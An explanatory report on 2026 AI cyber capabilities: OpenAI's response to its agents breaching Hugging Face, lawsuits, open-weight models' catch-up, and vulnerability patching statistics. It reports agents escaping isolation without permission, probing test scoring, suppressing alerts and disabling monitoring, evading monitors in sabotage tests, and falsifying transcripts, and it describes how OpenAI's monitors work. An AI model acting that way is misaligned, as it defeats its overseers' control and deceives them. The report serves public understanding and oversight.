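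OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. When a related security problem came up on 5 July, the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other, and the evaluations resumed once the immediate fault was dealt with. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs.

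Someone had already noticed, so more monitoring would not have fixed this part of the problem. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI responded with several overlapping pauses. It had already halted some research by 6 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements would stop. The table combines that announcement with later updates.

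| What OpenAI paused | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its strongest models could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | OpenAI reviewed them one by one before letting them resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, including some Astra training | For two weeks after the incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
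| Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | From 7 August | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra | After the incident | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | After the incident | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the pause delayed research on preventing another incident for less time than it delayed other research.

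The new environments keep riskier work away from the internet. OpenAI designed them so that compromising a single job or service isn't enough for an agent to reach the internet or the company's other networks. It also continuously tests these barriers by using its own models to attack them.

### Watching agents while they work

By 18 August, OpenAI required live monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covered every use with tools, including everyday coding by staff.

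Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

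OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack lasted more than two days, but a quicker agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

This monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. It also resolves much of the conflict between safe testing and accurate testing, because testers can leave a model's refusals turned off while a separate monitor checks for attacks on anything outside the test.

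OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is limited evidence that the monitor would catch future misbehavior, because the company had improved it using what it learned from that incident, and the next agent may misbehave in a different way.

Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. A later case arose in ordinary use. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) cites an October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Isolation is valuable partly because it can still contain an agent that the monitor has missed.

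### Encryption and a test before internal use

In February, OpenAI argued that High cyber skill alone did not trigger its framework's requirement for safeguards on use inside the company. By the time it released Astra in September, it said the framework did require them. Astra was rated above High, but by then the company had also seen what its agents could do without enough supervision.

OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can open them. A thief with a readable copy could run Astra without any of OpenAI's classifiers or account bans. Encryption protects stored copies but doesn't limit an agent that is already running, so it can't replace the monitoring.

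Astra models also have to pass an alignment test before OpenAI makes them widely available to its staff as coding agents. The test checks whether a model stays within what people have authorised. A model that passes still goes through a period of restricted use.

OpenAI has published some results from tests of this kind. In one, it gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. Without its production safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

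The first result is encouraging, but OpenAI built that test around an incident it already understood. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. The halved rate in the larger simulation may be a better guide to everyday work, and even at that rate OpenAI still needs its monitors.

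### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) by testing its models without adequate security and supervision. It also alleges that OpenAI's practices and misleading statements about safety broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the disputed practices.

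Neither claim depends on OpenAI having released the model. A law that covered only products on sale might not apply to the internal research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Much of the argument will probably concern whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable and says it was one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI's admissions support his claim. In February the company admitted that its internal monitoring was inadequate as a safeguard, and in August that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolation beforehand and that the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI was measuring how well its models attack software, so it had reason to expect that they might attack the software around them.

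OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added. The incidents at Google and Anthropic support his first point, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were good enough. The court has not yet decided any of this.

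Pennsylvania has joined a 15-state group seeking answers about the breach, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a test

In Europe, lawyers first have to settle whether the law applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

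The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The exemption arguably applies because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its own computers and never intended a real-world test. But the agents did not stay on those computers, and a real company had to deal with the intrusion.

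Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. OpenAI would also find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, if it had already put the model on the European market.

If the exemption applies, the Act would leave a large gap, because before release developers deliberately test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

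### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test a public model's safeguards by sending it requests, but an ordinary researcher has no similar way to find out whether OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints or whether its staff stop an agent within half an hour of being paged. Hugging Face has evidence of what the agents did on its servers, but not of what happened inside OpenAI beforehand.

The best independent account comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment from the company, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

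Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the three researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier warning signs in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, but the researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

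The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and verifying it was not part of their task, so the claim that a better monitor would have caught the agents a day earlier rests on OpenAI's word. The transcripts were also an imperfect record, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the ones the researchers evaluated.

METR wants future investigations to go further, so that investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

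In September, California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations that would have direct access to companies' records and publish their findings. Until those exist, a lawsuit is one of the few ways to demand records that a developer would rather keep private. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about the 80 incidents, and a court could order it to produce the relevant documents.

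## What happens when comparable models are released openly

Monitoring, vetting and account bans work only while the developer runs the model. On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, Z.ai published the weights of GLM‑5.2. Anyone could download a copy and run it without those controls.

Restricting one company's model keeps attackers from using its capabilities only until another company openly releases a model that can do the same work. How much the restriction helps depends on how long that takes and what defenders get done in the meantime.

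### What a developer can't take back

If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can update its classifiers for every customer at once. Z.ai can put stronger safeguards into its next model, but it cannot change existing copies of GLM‑5.2, which are on computers it knows nothing about. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model.

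Refusal training stays with a downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

Honest users also benefit from developers' lack of control over open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to a developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without worrying that someone will change or withdraw it. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. But a developer can't guarantee that the hospital's copy will stay available and also keep the ability to switch off an attacker's copy.

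### GLM‑5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, downloaded GLM‑5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model's cyber skill was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

In the table, the ExploitBench score is the share of possible signs of progress that a model showed across all 41 browser flaws. CTF‑Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

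| Model | ExploitBench | CTF‑Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM‑5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so an attacker with an ordinary account would get much less from them. GLM‑5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no bad purpose. GLM‑5.2 could therefore be the most useful model in the table for someone without trusted access, even though it has the lowest scores.

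In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a similar argument about criminal groups, which could use private agents to help with every stage of an attack. Unlike the spies who used Claude Code in 2025, such a group would leave no trace on a developer's servers. It would also pay less, since AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM‑5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

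In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading US models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%. NIST, which houses CAISI, published the results on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Such tests are most useful just before release, when the developer can still change its plans.

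Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM‑5.2 had in CAISI's earlier round, although the two rounds may have differed. The American average was also far above Mythos Preview's earlier score. Open models improved quickly that summer, while closed models also improved.

### GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work before publishing them. According to the company's own results, reported in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws on which Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. It scored lower than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

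A CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM‑5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the counts. GLM‑5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, GLM‑5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM‑5.2 failed at all of them.

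GLM‑5.3 was further behind the leading closed models at carrying out complete attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed these tests, competes with Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its way of releasing models is safer. But its finding is plausible because government testers have had similar experiences with other open models. Stronger refusal training would have helped only against people who did not modify the model.

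The newest comparison is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). AISI found that the two models performed about equally on new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a range called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and Kimi refused no requests.

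There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the range that both GPT‑6 Astra models had beaten. None of these networks had active defenders.

### The dispute over openness

Z.ai's case for GLM‑5.3 rested largely on its value for defence. The company worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms, and reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a code-scanning service that uses the model, and that cheap scanning could help companies secure their systems.

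An open model is also available to people whom trusted access programmes leave out. Daybreak's ordinary terms prevent the two testers from working for clients, but they can download GLM‑5.3 and start the same day.

According to KrASIA, Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. This resembles the American programmes, but Z.ai could enforce these limits only on its own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable models.

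OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits if governments and customers distrust open ones. But AISI, which does not sell models, also warns of the danger, calling the risk of misuse from releasing such a model "persistent and irreversible". It accepts that open models bring real benefits.

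The break-in at Hugging Face gave defenders of openness their best example, because the company turned to the open-weight model GLM‑5.2 after Anthropic's models refused to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, who considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

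Both are right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who could start using an unfamiliar model in the middle of an attack. Most hospitals don't have such engineers, so an openly released model helps them much less.

If open models at this level were as dangerous as some people feared in April, the damage should be visible by now. Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) argued in early October that even an open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine" in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM‑5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks then surged. By 30 October, he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word.

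The surge in disclosures doesn't settle the question, because defenders who search harder also produce more disclosures, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. A month is also too short to judge, since criminals need time to build a harness and choose targets. The early quiet is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but very little evidence about a slow rise in attacks.

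Delaying attackers' access to a capability can still be useful if they will eventually get it, and defenders then have more reason to use the months before they do. Some commentators nevertheless conclude that restriction is pointless. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5, and should focus on securing systems instead of limiting models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can be downloaded, already has that level of skill.

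### How long the head start lasted

The published estimates range from about four months to seven, partly because they measure different things.

| Test | Closed model | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's cyber tests; AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM‑5.2, June | About 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM‑5.2, June | Just under 7 months |
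| Anthropic's tests of exploit building | Mythos Preview, April | GLM‑5.3's weights, late August | Under 5 months |
| AISI's new simulated networks | Mythos 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, November | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models 6–7 months earlier | GLM‑5.3, in October | 6–7 months |

The differences depend partly on the skill being tested. AISI ran both sets of tests on GLM‑5.2 and found it four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. AISI trusts the long-attack figure less because it has fewer ranges for testing long attacks than it has short tasks. But Irregular's results for GLM‑5.3 show the same pattern, so open models probably take longer to catch up at whole operations than at single exploits.

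This kind of lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM‑5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) dates that comparison to October. Six to seven months before October is March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's figure may therefore describe much the same gap as Anthropic's tests do, plus the weeks since GLM‑5.3's release.

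Open models have a shorter lag on measures of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. Anyone who used these figures to plan for cyberattacks would probably expect comparable open models too soon.

The most relevant period for defenders lasted about 20 weeks, from 7 April, when the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, to around 28 August, when anyone could download GLM‑5.3. Two of those weeks came from Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights. By contrast, Opus 4.6 was public from the start, so in the four months between its release and GLM‑5.2's, everyone had access to the capability, but only under Anthropic's monitoring.

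Anthropic's head start was shorter than it had thought. In early June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published one in less than three months.

AISI measured a gap between closed and open models of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and finds that it has broadly held since. If it continues to hold, an open model comparable to GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Such a model would be able to attack better-secured networks than GLM‑5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro can.

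### Does restricting the model miss the system?

A restriction might fail even without a comparable open model, if a good harness could make up for a weaker model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument. The paper first appeared in May, before any of the releases described above, and its current, revised version calls restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

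The researchers, from institutes in Norway, wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities, then searched it with several copies of a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, less than half a percent as many as GLM‑5.3.

In the assisted version, the harness also searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program test inputs that the researchers had prepared, and detected crashes. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the parts they had built by hand, the model could not trigger any of the nine. It pointed to the right line for two of them and named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

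Riegler and colleagues conclude that capability is a property of the whole system, so testers should report the model's and the harness's contributions separately. They want whoever builds the harness to have a duty to assess the system, but European law does not clearly cover that role. The duty would apply to evaluators and companies that publish or rely on capability scores. They don't expect attackers to comply.

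They discuss several objections to their argument:

- **Restrictions still buy time.** They accept this, but argue that the time is worth less than policymakers think because comparable skill has already spread. Their main evidence is that GPT‑5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks.
- **Most attackers can't build a good harness.** They agree that this is true of the typical attacker, and that their own harness took months of expert work. They reply that policy is aimed mainly at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it.
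- **One small program proves little.** They accept this without reservation. They had adjusted the harness over five versions to find these nine flaws, so they rest their case on the difference between nine and zero.
- **Developers can't predict what others will get out of a model.** They admit that this is the best argument for restricting access, since a developer's own tests show only the least that a model can do.

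The experiment supports the point about measurement. Crediting the small model with nine flaws would have been badly wrong, because ordinary security tools found nearly all of them. Another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about restrictions on models. It shows that experts can build a tool that finds flaws they planted themselves, with hardly any help from AI, but not that a harness can make a weak model a substitute for Mythos Preview on software nobody has prepared. Riegler and colleagues didn't vary the model's size, and they don't claim that systems matter more than models.

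AgentFlow, another cited project, provides better evidence. With the model held fixed, success on a set of 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a real browser, though this took 192 graphics processors running for a week. The number of flaws Claude Code found rose from 17 to 83 when it received tools and written procedures, which supports the same conclusion.

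The model also matters a great deal. CAISI used the same version of ExploitBench for every model in its table, and Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM‑5.2. Restricting the stronger model therefore withholds capability that a better harness may only partly replace.

Riegler and colleagues' reply about buying time was weak when they wrote it, because GPT‑5.5 was a closed model with its own monitoring and filters, so its arrival gave attackers much less than an open release would have. Other developers have since caught up and published the weights of GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This provides the missing evidence and supports the paper's conclusion that restrictions aren't sufficient, but for a simpler reason than the paper gives.

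In the paper's other experiment, an AI judge rated 40% of automated attacks on the older model Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read the answers found nothing harmful that anyone could act on. After the same check, 45.8% of attacks on GPT‑4o still counted as successful. Only one person made these judgments, and only once, although automated graders agreed that GPT‑4o was much worse. Anthropic's jailbreak rates for GLM‑5.3 need similar care, because a safeguard can fail without the answer being useful to an attacker.

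### What a delay is worth when patches are slow

A head start protects people only from flaws that somebody finds, fixes and removes from their systems before it ends. In this invented example, defenders with a restricted model find 50 flaws a week. The table shows how many of them have been fixed on users' machines by the time attackers can download a comparable model.

| Head start | Time from finding a flaw to installing the fix | Flaws closed in time |
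|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 13 weeks | 350 |
| 20 weeks | 9 weeks | 550 |
| 24 weeks | 13 weeks | 550 |
| 20 weeks | 20 weeks or more | 0 |

In the first row, defenders find 1,000 flaws but patch in time only those they found in the first seven weeks. Patching four weeks faster helps exactly as much as delaying the open model by four weeks. Faster patching also keeps helping after the head start ends, whereas each new model would need its own delay. A two-week hold like Z.ai's would let defenders patch 100 more flaws in time here, if they had already spent months searching.

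Flaws that miss the deadline are still worth fixing, because a patch protects everyone who later installs it. But until users install it, the published fix also helps attackers find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested how quickly an open model could use such fixes to exploit flaws. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's source code before the update reaches users. GLM‑5.3 turned these fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

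Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, stress that this was a controlled test and say the browser has more than 200 million users. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. But users can't protect themselves by updating until the software's maintainers release a fix, and only the maintainers can shorten that wait.

No head start can cover these cases, because each new fix opens another gap after the open model is out. The same applies to owners who delay installing an available update. A site owner who still had not installed a July fix in September would have gained no protection from the months of restricted access, because by then attackers could download a model able to turn that fix into an exploit.

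## What defenders have done with the head start

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The head start lasted about 20 weeks.

When a model flags a possible flaw, people still have to check that it is real, report it, write a patch and install the patch. Flaws are delayed at each stage, so the number flagged can be many times the number repaired.

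### Thousands of candidates, hundreds of patches

The most detailed public figures cover the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Security researchers, nearly all at six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

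Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from the checked candidates to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. This assumes the unchecked candidates were as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 such flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the company's public tally. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

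| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 (only those rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No count | No count |

Reports roughly tripled and patches rose more than sixfold. By November, maintainers had still patched only about one reported flaw in eight, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

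Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details are published. But even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some of the May reports may have been duplicates and Anthropic can miss a patch that maintainers release without an announcement. In May the company reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average presumably leaves out the slowest cases because it covers only flaws that already had a patch.

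The head start ended in late August, when GLM‑5.3 became available for anyone to download. In early September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger misses many patches, but the fuller count had reached only 629 two months later. Maintainers had therefore patched roughly 200 to 600 of these open-source flaws before attackers could download a comparable model.

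The high share of real flaws is also a poor guide to what maintainers receive. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without a check by an outside firm, in many cases because they had asked for that. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports that had been through this check. Some of the remaining flaws were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic had lacked the capacity to report others.

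### The argument over Anthropic's ledger

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, called the November figures "a staggering failure" in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared his figures with Anthropic's. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Garrity's own research suggests this, since he traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

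Garrity also misread the "duplicate" label, which more than 1,600 findings now have, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. A flaw that someone else already knew about is labeled "withdrawn", a group of 419 that also includes retractions and edited entries.

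Anthropic's count of reports sent to maintainers fell between October and November because many were duplicates. Some maintainers presumably had to work through the same flaw twice.

Outsiders can check part of this record. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so once Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether the flaw is real. Many of the ledger's 7,349 entries still show no project name or description, although Garrity describes them all as public.

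### Companies that fix their own code

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in software they build or maintain. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic published the total, Glasswing's largest figure, without saying how many had been repaired. Cornelißen points out that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own product, the flaw never appears in the public record.

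The evidence is better for a few individual partners. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while it was testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is open source, so outsiders can look at the changes, and it normally updates itself, so most users probably got the fixes soon. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

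HackerOne tried Mythos 5 on its own code for 30 days in July. Aggarwal's *Project Glasswing* describes a critical flaw that the company fixed in under 48 hours. The flaw came from three changes that were each safe on their own, so reviewers who looked at them separately had no reason to object. The first relied on another part of the system to restrict its input, the second added an unrestricted input for a different purpose, and the third merged the two. The flaw was not exploitable as HackerOne was running its software at the time, but another routine change could have exposed it.

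Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, also made repairs quickly. They used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to these customers fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. The comparison also suggests that a better model would not help open-source maintainers much.

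### OpenAI's findings in Firefox and Linux

When OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber in November, it said its researchers had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The researchers also showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously reported. OpenAI sent suggested fixes with its reports, and Mozilla had begun distributing updates by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

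The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT‑5.6 Sol had built 166 with the same harness. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The exploits let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

One organisation can ship a Firefox fix to nearly everyone who uses it, but the kernel is inside phones, servers and household devices from thousands of companies, each with its own update schedule. Shao doesn't say how many of the 588 flaws have a patch. OpenAI had also reported finding more than 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" in August, which may overlap with the later count.

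All of the Linux numbers come from OpenAI. The several hundred working exploits should save the kernel's maintainers time checking the bugs. But until users install the patches, a spy agency would also want to steal the exploits.

In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme to help with repairs, with the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits engineers check the models' findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді*, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA).

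In the best-documented case, the security firm Calif used GPT‑5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating maintainers, researchers and security providers, according to its *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, and firms including Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the announcement. These can include filters that block attacks on sites whose owners have not yet updated.

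Several companies worked for two months on one PHP disclosure. That much work made sense because so many sites use PHP, but nobody could do the same for each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported.

### Why maintainers can't keep up

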